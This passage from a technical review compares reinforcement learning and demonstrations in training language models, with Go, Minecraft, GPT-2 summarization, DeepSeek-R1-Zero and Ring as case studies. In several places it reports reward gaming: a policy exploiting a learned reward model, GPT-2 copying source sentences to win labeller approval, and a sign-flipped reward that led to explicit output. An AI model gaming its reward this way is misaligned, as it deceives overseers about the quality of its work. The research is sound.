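When B and C are both correct and $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the 75–25 mix. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the base model filtered to its correct answers the natural target for RL with a 0/1 reward, but points out that the standard objective cannot use this target directly. The reverse KL to it is infinite for any model that gives a wrong answer any probability. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL, which trades precision against diversity. In the experiments of *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), pass@k fell with a reverse KL penalty or no penalty and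 rose with a forward KL penalty.

### Errors that accumulate

SFT trains a model to continue text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use the model continues its own text. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this mismatch can leave the learner far behind the demonstrator. Their bound on this gap grows with the square of the task's length.

In the worst case, a single mistake puts the learner in situations the demonstrator never faced, and it gets every later step wrong. If the probability of a first mistake is 0.001 at each step, the learner averages about 4.9 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of errors. If it could recover at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. As a remedy, Ross and Bagnell trained the learner over several episodes, gradually shifting control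 from the demonstrator's policy to the learned one, and tested this on a racing game and on Mario Bros. RL on a model's own rollouts also removes the mismatch, since the model trains on the text it produces.

For years many researchers took the quadratic growth to be a property of behaviour cloning itself. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it depends on the loss and the type of model. They analyse the logarithmic loss, which is the one language models use. If $J$ is the expected total reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

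$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{learner}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. If the reward is a single score for the whole answer, long answers need no more demonstrations than short ones. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals the length and the growth is linear.

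The proof compares whole answers instead of single steps. Until the learner and the demonstrator first disagree, they have been in the same situations, so it makes no difference which of them was in control. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's quadratic growth, which assumes a fixed error rate per step. Under the conditions of the newer theorem, a given number of demonstrations limits the chance of any disagreement in the whole answer, so the error rate per step has to fall as the task gets longer.

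Transformers meet one of those conditions, since they use the same weights at every position. With separate weights for each step, quadratic growth can return. The other two conditions are doubtful for language models. One is that some setting of the weights reproduces the demonstrator exactly, which is unlikely for a small model imitating a mathematician. The other is that the demonstrator always responds to the same situation in the same way. People don't, and when responses vary, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks more slowly, with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, task length made little difference in a walking simulation and an Atari game. But when a transformer had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, longer sequences caused larger losses. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policy that longer sequences require.

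Text also differs from driving because a model cannot take back a token. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains RL's advantage, unless the model has some way to backtrack. A model that reasons at length can write that an earlier step was wrong, but error-free demonstrations contain no examples of this, just as Pomerleau's careful driver never showed the network how to return to the middle of the road.

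### Learning from failures

RL with a baseline can learn from a wrong answer, which SFT cannot do. When B and C are both correct, the success rate is 0.4, and using it as the baseline gives a sampled A an advantage of $-0.4$. The update on the three logits is $(-0.16, +0.12, +0.04)$, so a single failure makes both correct answers more likely, even though neither has been demonstrated.

This works well here because there is only one wrong answer. On a real question, nearly all the other possible responses are wrong too, so a failure rules out very little. A 0/1 reward carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At one success in a thousand, the average is about 0.011 bits per rollout. A demonstration picks out one good response from an enormous number of possible ones. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists it as an open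 problem to establish when 0/1 rewards are enough and when richer supervision is necessary.

Imitation is most useful where every rollout fails and GRPO gives no gradient. *Distill Where You Fail* tests this with on-policy distillation. From 57,000 maths questions, the researchers selected about 2,000 that a small student model got wrong in all eight attempts and its teacher got right in all eight. Training on those questions alone worked better than training on the full set.

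### What the starting model has to contain

RL needs a success to reinforce. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is $1-(1-p)^N$ (the pass@k formula), so a 95% chance requires about $3/p$ tries. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, $p$ is about one in a million, and the developer would need to sample about three million rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

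An answer with probability zero in the base model stays at zero. RL never samples it, so it never rewards it, and the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies its probability by a finite number. A softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities) never gives exactly zero, so in practice the limit is whether the developer can draw enough samples to find a rare answer. A KL penalty adds a second limit. At $\beta = 0.5$ and a maximum reward of 1, $\pi^*$ makes no answer more than 7.4 times as likely as it was in the base model.

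Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this into a theory of *coverage*, meaning how much probability the base model gives to good responses. Their coverage coefficient is the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ over all responses. Informally, it is the number of responses one has to draw from the base model to get a good one. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, it is about 4.5.

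They count how often the algorithm checks a reward separately from how often it samples a response. A method that explores deliberately can keep the number of reward checks low even if coverage is poor. But they prove that any algorithm in their framework that uses few checks needs roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient, or $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ if that is smaller, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. In their construction, one hidden response earns the reward. The algorithm can either search blindly through settings of the weights, which takes exponentially long, or keep sampling from the base model until the response appears. They also give an algorithm that gets close to the lower limits on both checks and samples.

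Exploring step by step can take far less computation. Under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. In the 20-step example, a factor of a million would become a factor of two at each step.

These theorems cover models in which only the last layer is trained, and the lower bound uses a single prompt. In practice, RL changes every layer and trains on many prompts at once, so success on easy prompts can make success on harder ones more likely. The bound therefore does not show that RL is limited to what the base model can already produce on each prompt.

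Pre-training supplies the coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure how often a response drawn from the training data is at least $N$ times as likely under the data as under the model. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best, succeeds if and only if this frequency is small. They prove that next-token prediction reduces this frequency faster than it reduces the average loss, which grows with the length of the text. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, the KL divergence from the data kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and at large $N$ coverage predicted pass@N better. So the checkpoint with the lowest loss isn't always the best one to start RL from. The theory assumes that the data contain good responses to the task at some reasonable rate, and that some setting of the model's weights matches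 the data distribution exactly.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a problem where coverage starts out good, with a coefficient of at most 6, but gets worse as the reward rises. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and staying there takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, with or without a KL penalty. The gradients in this construction are exact, so more rollouts per question would not help. This is a worst case, and it is unknown how often real training comes near it.

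### A task where prediction alone falls short

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task simple enough for proofs. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is their product, called the parity. Most training examples give only the answer, but a fraction $p$ of the examples are long and write out the running product after each number. Neural networks find it extremely hard to learn to produce the parity in one step, but easy to learn to multiply one number at a time.

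A model trained by next-token prediction copies the mixture. It writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise gives a short guess, which is right half the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, can do worse. The most likely first token is the first number in the list, because every long solution begins with it and half of the short answers equal it. After that token, the model continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$. When $p$ is below 1/3, stopping is more likely, so greedy decoding is no more accurate than chance. With 50 numbers and $p = 0.25$, transformers were still guessing after about ten million examples.

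RL changes the mixture of long and short solutions. Among the model's correct answers, long ones have weight $p$ and short ones $(1-p)/2$, so each round of training on correct answers doubles the odds of a long solution. From $p = 0.25$, one round raises the share of long solutions to 0.4, which is past the threshold. From $p = 0.01$, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model trained with STaR and a reward that checks every step. In their experiments with transformers, rewarding only the final answer usually worked as well, and greedy accuracy rose to 100% after relatively few samples. The exception was STaR, which became unstable at high sampling temperatures, partly because it does not learn from incorrect answers.

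The proof gives a clear case in which prediction followed by RL succeeds but prediction alone would need an impractical amount of data. However, the training data already contained the method, so RL did not discover it. At $p = 0.75$, next-token prediction solved the task without RL, so a developer who knew which examples were good could have obtained the same result by selecting data. When nobody knows this in advance, the reward can select the good method instead, provided the model has learned it in pre-training. When the examples were products of seven-digit numbers and only 10% showed the working, the model did not learn the long method in pre-training, and RL failed in all three runs.

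Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school maths problems, with the reasoning removed from 95% of them. With RL, the model quickly reached the accuracy of one fine-tuned on all the reasoning, then exceeded it with solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. They suspect that the later gains came from Llama's original pre-training. The theorem does not cover such gains, because it assumes that pre-training and RL involve the same task and that every written-out solution is correct.

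### Why RL helps if it adds no information

Swamy and colleagues also show precisely why it is puzzling that RL on a learned reward model beats fitting a policy directly to the same preferences. They prove that the two methods produce the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same functions and optimization is perfect.

In practice they did not. The researchers trained Pythia language models to summarize posts using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that fits a policy to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the offline version, the pairs came from the preference dataset. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the same dataset picked the best and worst as a new pair. With everything else the same, the online version consistently did better. Nearly tripling the number of posts for the online version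 hardly changed the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimization easier.

If online training helps because a good summary is easier to recognize than to write, as they argue, its advantage should vanish when checking is as hard as writing. They first tested two-word summaries, where online training gained about 1% at best. They then used a reward that counts word overlap with a human-written reference, so that a perfect checker would have to contain the references, and online training gained nothing. More offline training still raised that score slightly, so the models had not reached a ceiling. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also about as good at choosing summaries as reward models of the policy's size. This is good evidence, but it covers only summarization and fairly small models.

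The puzzle mostly goes away when a program checks the model's output. A proof checker's result on a new proof is information that no demonstration contained, so the model can keep learning through RL after imitation has used up its data. Maths questions with stored answers are an intermediate case. The answers are fixed data, like demonstrations, but they come without reasoning, and RL has to find reasoning that leads to them.

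## Earlier systems: imitation first, or reward alone

A program can use the rules of Go to determine who won a finished game. Go therefore gives a learner an exact reward that is easy to compute, and DeepMind used the game to test how much such a learner needs human demonstrations.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo began with behaviour cloning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the human's next move in 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. On positions outside the training data, it was correct 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. They then trained a copy of the network with REINFORCE. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Cloning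 took about three weeks and RL took one day, both on 50 graphics processors. The RL-trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The cloned network was better than the stronger RL network at proposing moves for the search to consider. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while RL optimizes for a single best one. This looks like an early case of sharpening, since the RL network was better with one try at a move and the cloned network was better when a search could try many. RL did help the search judge positions, since a value network trained on the RL network's games was more useful for this than one based on the cloned network. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October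 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started its network from random weights and had the program play against itself. Before each move, it ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network. The network then learned to predict who won the game and which moves the search preferred. The part of the loss that covers moves is

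$$-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

where $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for move $a$ and $p_a$ is the network's. This is the loss used in behaviour cloning, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so imitating it made the network stronger, which made the next search stronger too.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), said this suggested that AIs based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

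The score is weak evidence for that conclusion, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When the researchers trained several network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and merging the move and value networks into one added about 600 more. By the usual Elo formula, a player with a 1,200-point lead wins about 999 games in 1,000, so the design alone could explain winning every game. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) nevertheless gave most of the credit to the change of algorithm.

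The researchers also trained a network of the new design on human games. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training, although the human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. This comparison is fairer, but it tests RL against imitation alone. AlphaGo Master is the relevant opponent for testing whether imitation helps as a first stage, because it used the same RL algorithm and network design but started from a network trained on human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. Master also used hand-designed input features and an older way of evaluating positions, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games. It does show that a program could become the strongest Go player of its time without learning from human games.

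Go suits this approach unusually well. Even a game between two random players has a winner, so the reward is informative from the first game. The program plays against itself, so it keeps winning about half its games as it improves, and a win-or-lose reward is most informative at that rate. It can also use the rules to simulate any continuation exactly, and a typical position has only about 250 legal moves.

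OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at every step. If a question has one correct answer of 20 tokens, a model that picked tokens at random would write it about once in $10^{94}$ tries. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) write that RL on language models always starts from a pre-trained model because the number of possible actions is enormous and rewards are extremely rare.

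The name "zero RL" is therefore slightly misleading, because the procedure is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. A developer who applies RL directly to a base model skips the SFT demonstrations, but the model has already learned from the far larger set of demonstrations in the pre-training corpus.

### Learning Minecraft from online video

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) applied behaviour cloning and then RL to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. It is probably the clearest case of cloning used as pre-training for RL. Like a language model's training data, most of the demonstrations came from the web and were made by people who were not trying to teach a machine.

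A video shows what happened in the game but not which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action at each frame. Inferring an action is easier than deciding what to do next, because the model also sees later frames. If a menu has just opened, the player probably pressed the key that opens it. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right. The researchers then searched the web for Minecraft video, found about 270,000 hours, and kept about 70,000 hours of suitable play. The inverse dynamics model labelled these with actions, and a network with half a billion parameters learned to predict each action from past frames only.

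The cloned network could chop down trees and occasionally build a crafting table, making 0.19 tables per hour compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Like a base model, it reproduced the range of things people do, and nobody could direct it to get a particular item.

RL then gave it a goal, to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The reward paid for each item along the way, with 1 point for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. The researchers used a smaller version of the network, with 248 million parameters, and ran about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. They compared four set-ups:

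| Starting point for RL | KL penalty | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | no | sticks, occasionally |
| Cloned from all the videos | yes | iron ore and furnaces |
| Also cloned from early-game videos | no | crafting tables |
| Also cloned from early-game videos | yes | diamond pickaxes |

RL from random weights earned almost no reward, even though the reward function covered every small step. To collect one log, a player already facing a tree must attack it for 60 frames in a row. A policy that attacked at random in half of all frames would do this about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

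The run from the cloned network got much further but never learned to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think the network's initial probability of smelting was too low even when it had the materials, which would be a failure of coverage. The best run added a second round of cloning, on videos whose descriptions suggested the player was starting a new world. After RL, this model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For human players with the same goal, the figures were 57%, 15% and 12%.

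In the terms used for language models, the run that stalled at smelting was direct RL and the best run was SFT followed by RL. This comparison favors including the SFT stage, although each result comes from a single training run. The choice of demonstrations also mattered. In a preliminary test, the researchers tried a second round of cloning on contractors building houses, which produced a model far better at crafting before RL. That model led at first, but the one cloned from early-game videos overtook it after 800,000 episodes, so skill before RL did not predict which model would end up ahead.

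### How the penalty kept the cloned skills

A model cannot earn the reward for smelting iron until it has learned to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and build a furnace. Every update made while it learns these steps also changes weights that later skills depend on, and no reward reinforces those skills yet. Without a KL penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, and the model could make only the four items it could already make before RL. The researchers tried five learning rates for this run and reported the best, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the result.

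The penalty was $\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{cloned}}, \pi_\theta)$, with the frozen cloned policy as the first argument. This is the forward, mass-covering direction, which suits keeping rarely used skills available. InstructGPT's penalty uses the opposite order.

The penalty also replaced a common bonus for random behavior. When the model hasn't learned which action is better, the penalty pulls it towards what a human player might do, which is much more likely to reach new situations than pressing keys at random.

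A strong penalty kept the model from learning to increase its reward, but a weak one let it lose the skills. The researchers therefore started with $\rho = 0.2$ and reduced it by 0.05% after each iteration, to about 0.027 after 4,000 iterations. By then the model had learned many of the later skills, and the reward could preserve them in place of the penalty.

### Human preferences and GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RL without SFT to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their method was close to the one InstructGPT later used after SFT. Both used a reward model and a KL penalty, but in the 2019 work people picked the best of four responses instead of ranking them all.

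Two of the four tasks asked for a continuation of a passage from a book, either in a cheerful tone or with vivid physical description. For these, the researchers first trained GPT-2 on a corpus of books with the ordinary next-token loss, so RL did not start from the plain model. The corpus was not limited to cheerful or vivid writing, so this step resembled mid-training more than SFT. After RL using 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the model's continuations to those it produced before RL 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

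The other two tasks were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and here RL started directly from the pre-trained GPT-2. The prompt was the text followed by "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary, so the base model already sometimes produced something like a summary. The largest runs used 60,000 comparisons. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the base model's 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 91% for news.

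The researchers also ran RL after SFT on human-written summaries, which allows a direct comparison:

| Measure (Reddit posts / news) | RL from GPT-2 | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by labellers | 80% / 74% | 20% / 26% |
| Word overlap with human summaries (ROUGE) | 11.2 / 28.7 | 12.5 / 31.6 |
| Whole sentences copied from the source | 71% / 98% | 6% / 30% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 / 29 | 11 / 20 |

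The labellers clearly preferred the model trained with RL alone, but mostly because it had learned to copy sentences. Copied sentences are usually true, and the instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. A labeller can also check for copying very quickly. The same labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, and they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were not measuring the quality the researchers intended.

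The copying rates are more informative than the preferences because they show that SFT had a lasting effect on which solution RL found. Both models were trained with the same kind of reward, but the one trained from GPT-2 learned to copy, while the one trained after SFT mostly kept paraphrasing, as it had learned to do from the demonstrations. In this case the effect of SFT was partly harmful, because the model often paraphrased badly, for instance by swapping names.

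In one run on the cheerfulness task, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text people would have rated worst. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the output stayed close to natural language. Because the instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed only when the run had finished.

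### The return to demonstrations

A single system can show that a training route is possible, as GPT-2's summaries did for RL without SFT. To show that the route is the best one, researchers need a second system that differs only in the stage being tested, and preferably several runs of each. The closest comparisons from these years gave mixed results. In Go, Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero counted against starting from human games. The Minecraft results were evidence for an extra round of cloning, and which method produced better summaries depended on the measure.

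For language models, OpenAI returned to SFT before RL with InstructGPT in 2022. A likely reason is that InstructGPT had to handle a wider range of tasks, and no cue like "TL;DR:" works for every request. In 2026, Shen and colleagues still described SFT followed by RL as the typical order.

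## Reports from two large runs: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Ring-2.5-1T-Zero

In 2025 researchers again trained language models using RL without demonstrations, at a much larger scale than the GPT-2 experiments and with a reward that a program could compute. DeepSeek first described its model R1-Zero that January, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a fuller account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature*, with a long supplement. In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported a similar run in *Ring-Zero*, on a trillion-parameter model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero.

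### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. They put each question into a short template that describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with separate pairs of tags for the reasoning and the answer. They left out advice on how to reason, such as checking one's work, because they wanted to see what RL would produce by itself.

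The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy part compared the final answer with a stored one or ran the model's code against tests, and the format part checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. Guo and colleagues did not use a reward model because they had found that a policy learns to exploit one during long training runs. The questions covered maths, programming, science and logic, but not mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

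The researchers used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per update, or about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 updates. Responses could have up to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 from update 8,200 onwards. The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. Every 400 updates, the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to the base model. Even with a fixed reference, the penalty would set no practical limit, because under the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ a reward of 1 could multiply an answer's odds by $e^{1000}$.

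According to the article's supplement, the run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 processors, which would cost $202,000 at rental prices, not counting pre-training. The supplement's count of about 80,000 reasoning questions is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' description of the run as 1.6 passes through the data, which would imply about 208,000 questions.

### Scores and response length

The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 questions rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though the January report had given a final accuracy of 71.0%. Human competitors averaged 37.8%. Taking the most common of several answers raised R1-Zero's accuracy to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition questions graded by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level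 rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early in training.

The 2024 AIME took place before July 2024, when the base model's training data ends, so the data could have included its questions. DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question, which removed about six million maths texts, but it acknowledges in the supplement that paraphrases can get through. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad (CNMO) is a better test because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model with SFT and RL but without long reasoning, scored 43.2%. Memorized questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

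Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but they also report that length and accuracy both jumped at update 8,200, when they doubled the length limit. So at least some of the growth resulted from the researchers' decision. GRPO's original division by length, which Liu and colleagues criticized for favoring long wrong answers, may also have contributed if Guo and colleagues used it.

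### The "aha moment"

The best-known result is a single example in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation. RL had included no demonstrations of this, and Guo and colleagues present it as a strategy the model developed because the reward encouraged it. The extract they print does not show that restarting helped, because the second attempt begins with the same squaring step and the extract ends before the answer.

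They also counted words across the whole run. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. This is weak evidence if the count is raw, as it appears to be, because responses grew longer by a similar factor or more, so the model could have produced the increase without reflecting more often per page. A sevenfold rise also means the starting count was above zero.

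The counts for "wait" alone are more convincing. The word was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after update 8,000. Longer responses alone would not produce such an uneven pattern. However, the sharp rise came at about the time the researchers doubled the length limit, which gave the model more room to start a solution again.

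According to Liu and colleagues, several groups reported the same moment within days in models with one to seven billion parameters, usually along with longer responses. Liu's team then re-examined these claims, partly by checking how often base models write such passages before any RL.

### Why DeepSeek put demonstrations back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The base model had trained mostly on these two languages, and the reward for a correct answer didn't depend on how many languages the reasoning used. R1-Zero also did poorly on tasks that its RL questions didn't cover. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output, it scored 46.6%, while its base model scored 58.6%.

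DeepSeek's released model, R1, therefore went through four stages:

1. SFT of the base model on a few thousand long worked solutions, which DeepSeek calls "cold-start" data.
2. RL on reasoning questions, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. SFT of the base model again, now on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were solutions sampled from the model after stage 2 and filtered for correctness and readability. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks, and came partly from V3's fine-tuning data.
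4. RL on a mixture of tasks, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness alongside the rule-based rewards.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
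| Exact instructions (IF-Eval, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Software engineering (Aider-Polyglot, %) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0, % preferred) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold-start data mostly fixed instruction-following but left the model well behind R1-Zero in maths. RL on reasoning questions closed much of that gap. The large SFT stage helped most with software engineering, and the last RL stage helped most with general requests. The researchers used preference rewards only for the final 400 of that last stage's 1,700 updates. When they used such a reward for longer, the reward kept rising while the model's programming scores fell.

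DeepSeek tested the language reward separately, on a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as RL went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. This is one of the few controlled comparisons in the report, and it suggests that making the output more readable slightly reduces performance.

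DeepSeek's stated reasons for using demonstrations changed. In January, *DeepSeek-R1* listed a more stable start to RL, readability and better performance. The supplement describes the motivation as "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking. The cold-start data therefore uses "I", where R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. The supplement also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that the style mainly reflects choices made by DeepSeek's engineers. The product explanation fits the table better, since R1 barely beats R1-Zero on AIME and does worse on CNMO.

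Most of the demonstrations began as R1-Zero outputs, so using them was also not a return to the InstructGPT recipe. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results.

One run is enough to show that RL can raise this base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without SFT. DeepSeek had a stronger hypothesis, that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Testing that would take a second run with the same base model, questions and number of updates, but starting from human demonstrations. The closest thing to a control is R1 after stage 2, which scored lower than R1-Zero on both maths tests. But R1's demonstrations came from R1-Zero, it had an additional language reward, and its responses were limited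 to 32,768 tokens throughout training. Since R1-Zero improved abruptly when its limit doubled, R1's shorter limit might explain much of the difference.

### Ring's four phases

Tang and colleagues, mostly from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, studied how direct RL works on a larger model. Their base model, Ling-2.5-1T-Base, has a trillion parameters and uses 63 billion for each token. They trained it on maths in four phases.

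The first phase, direct RL, began with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response and doubled the limit every 800 updates up to 64,000. The loss sums over all tokens without dividing by the response's length, so a long correct answer gets more total weight than a short one. This pushed the base model, which tended to write short responses, towards long reasoning, but it also made the model write more on easy questions it already answered correctly.

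The second phase, *self-distillation*, uses SFT. The researchers sampled several answers to each question from the RL-trained model, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model remove any parts it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these shortened answers.

RL resumed in the third phase, now with each response's loss divided by its length and without a KL penalty. In the fourth phase, the model learned to work at three levels of effort, with a different system prompt for each.

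| Model and phase | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1T, first RL phase | 84.2% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| 1T, self-distillation | 88.1% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| 1T, second RL phase | 92.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| 1T, third RL phase, high effort | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |
| 104B, first RL phase | 65.3% | 50.3% | not given |
| 104B, SFT on an RL-trained model's answers | 78.0% | 62.6% | not given |
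| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 98.3% | 96.7% | 91.4% |

HMMT is a university-run contest for high-school students, and IMOAnswerBench contains harder, olympiad-style questions. Tang and colleagues call the results competitive with frontier models, which is fair for AIME, but the model trails GPT-5.5 by nearly 19 points on the other two tests. The last phase slightly reduced accuracy but made answer length controllable. At low effort, the model used about 2,400 tokens per answer instead of about 21,000 and scored 68.8% on AIME 2026.

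The smaller model in the table has 104 billion parameters and went through the same first phase. It trained for 5,200 updates but still scored far below the larger model, which trained for 3,600. Tang and colleagues conclude that massive size is "a fundamental prerequisite" for effective direct RL. Two model sizes with one main run each are too little evidence for that conclusion, and the smaller model's 65.3% is a respectable score for a model trained without SFT demonstrations.

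The smaller model did much better when the researchers skipped RL and fine-tuned it on answers from an RL-trained expert, presumably the trillion-parameter model. DeepSeek had found the same with Qwen2.5-32B, which did better after fine-tuning on R1's solutions than after RL. For a developer who already has a stronger model, fine-tuning a small model on its answers seems better than RL. This method cannot produce the first strong model, though, so RL still has a role at the largest scale.

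### Keeping the run stable

Direct RL has to make rare tokens more likely, because a base model seldom writes out its reasoning step by step. In PPO and GRPO, the clipping rule cancels the gradient of a token whose probability has already moved too far. Tang and colleagues instead capped the token's weight and kept its gradient. In their comparison, methods that gave rare tokens more influence learned faster but became unstable more easily.

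Training was unstable partly because the researchers, like many developers, used one program to generate rollouts and another to compute updates. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. Suppose the generating program gives a rare token a probability of 0.0010 and the training program gives it 0.0012. A ratio computed only from the generating program's probabilities is 1, which doesn't correct for the difference. Dividing the training program's probability by the generating program's gives 1.2, the right correction for how the token was sampled.

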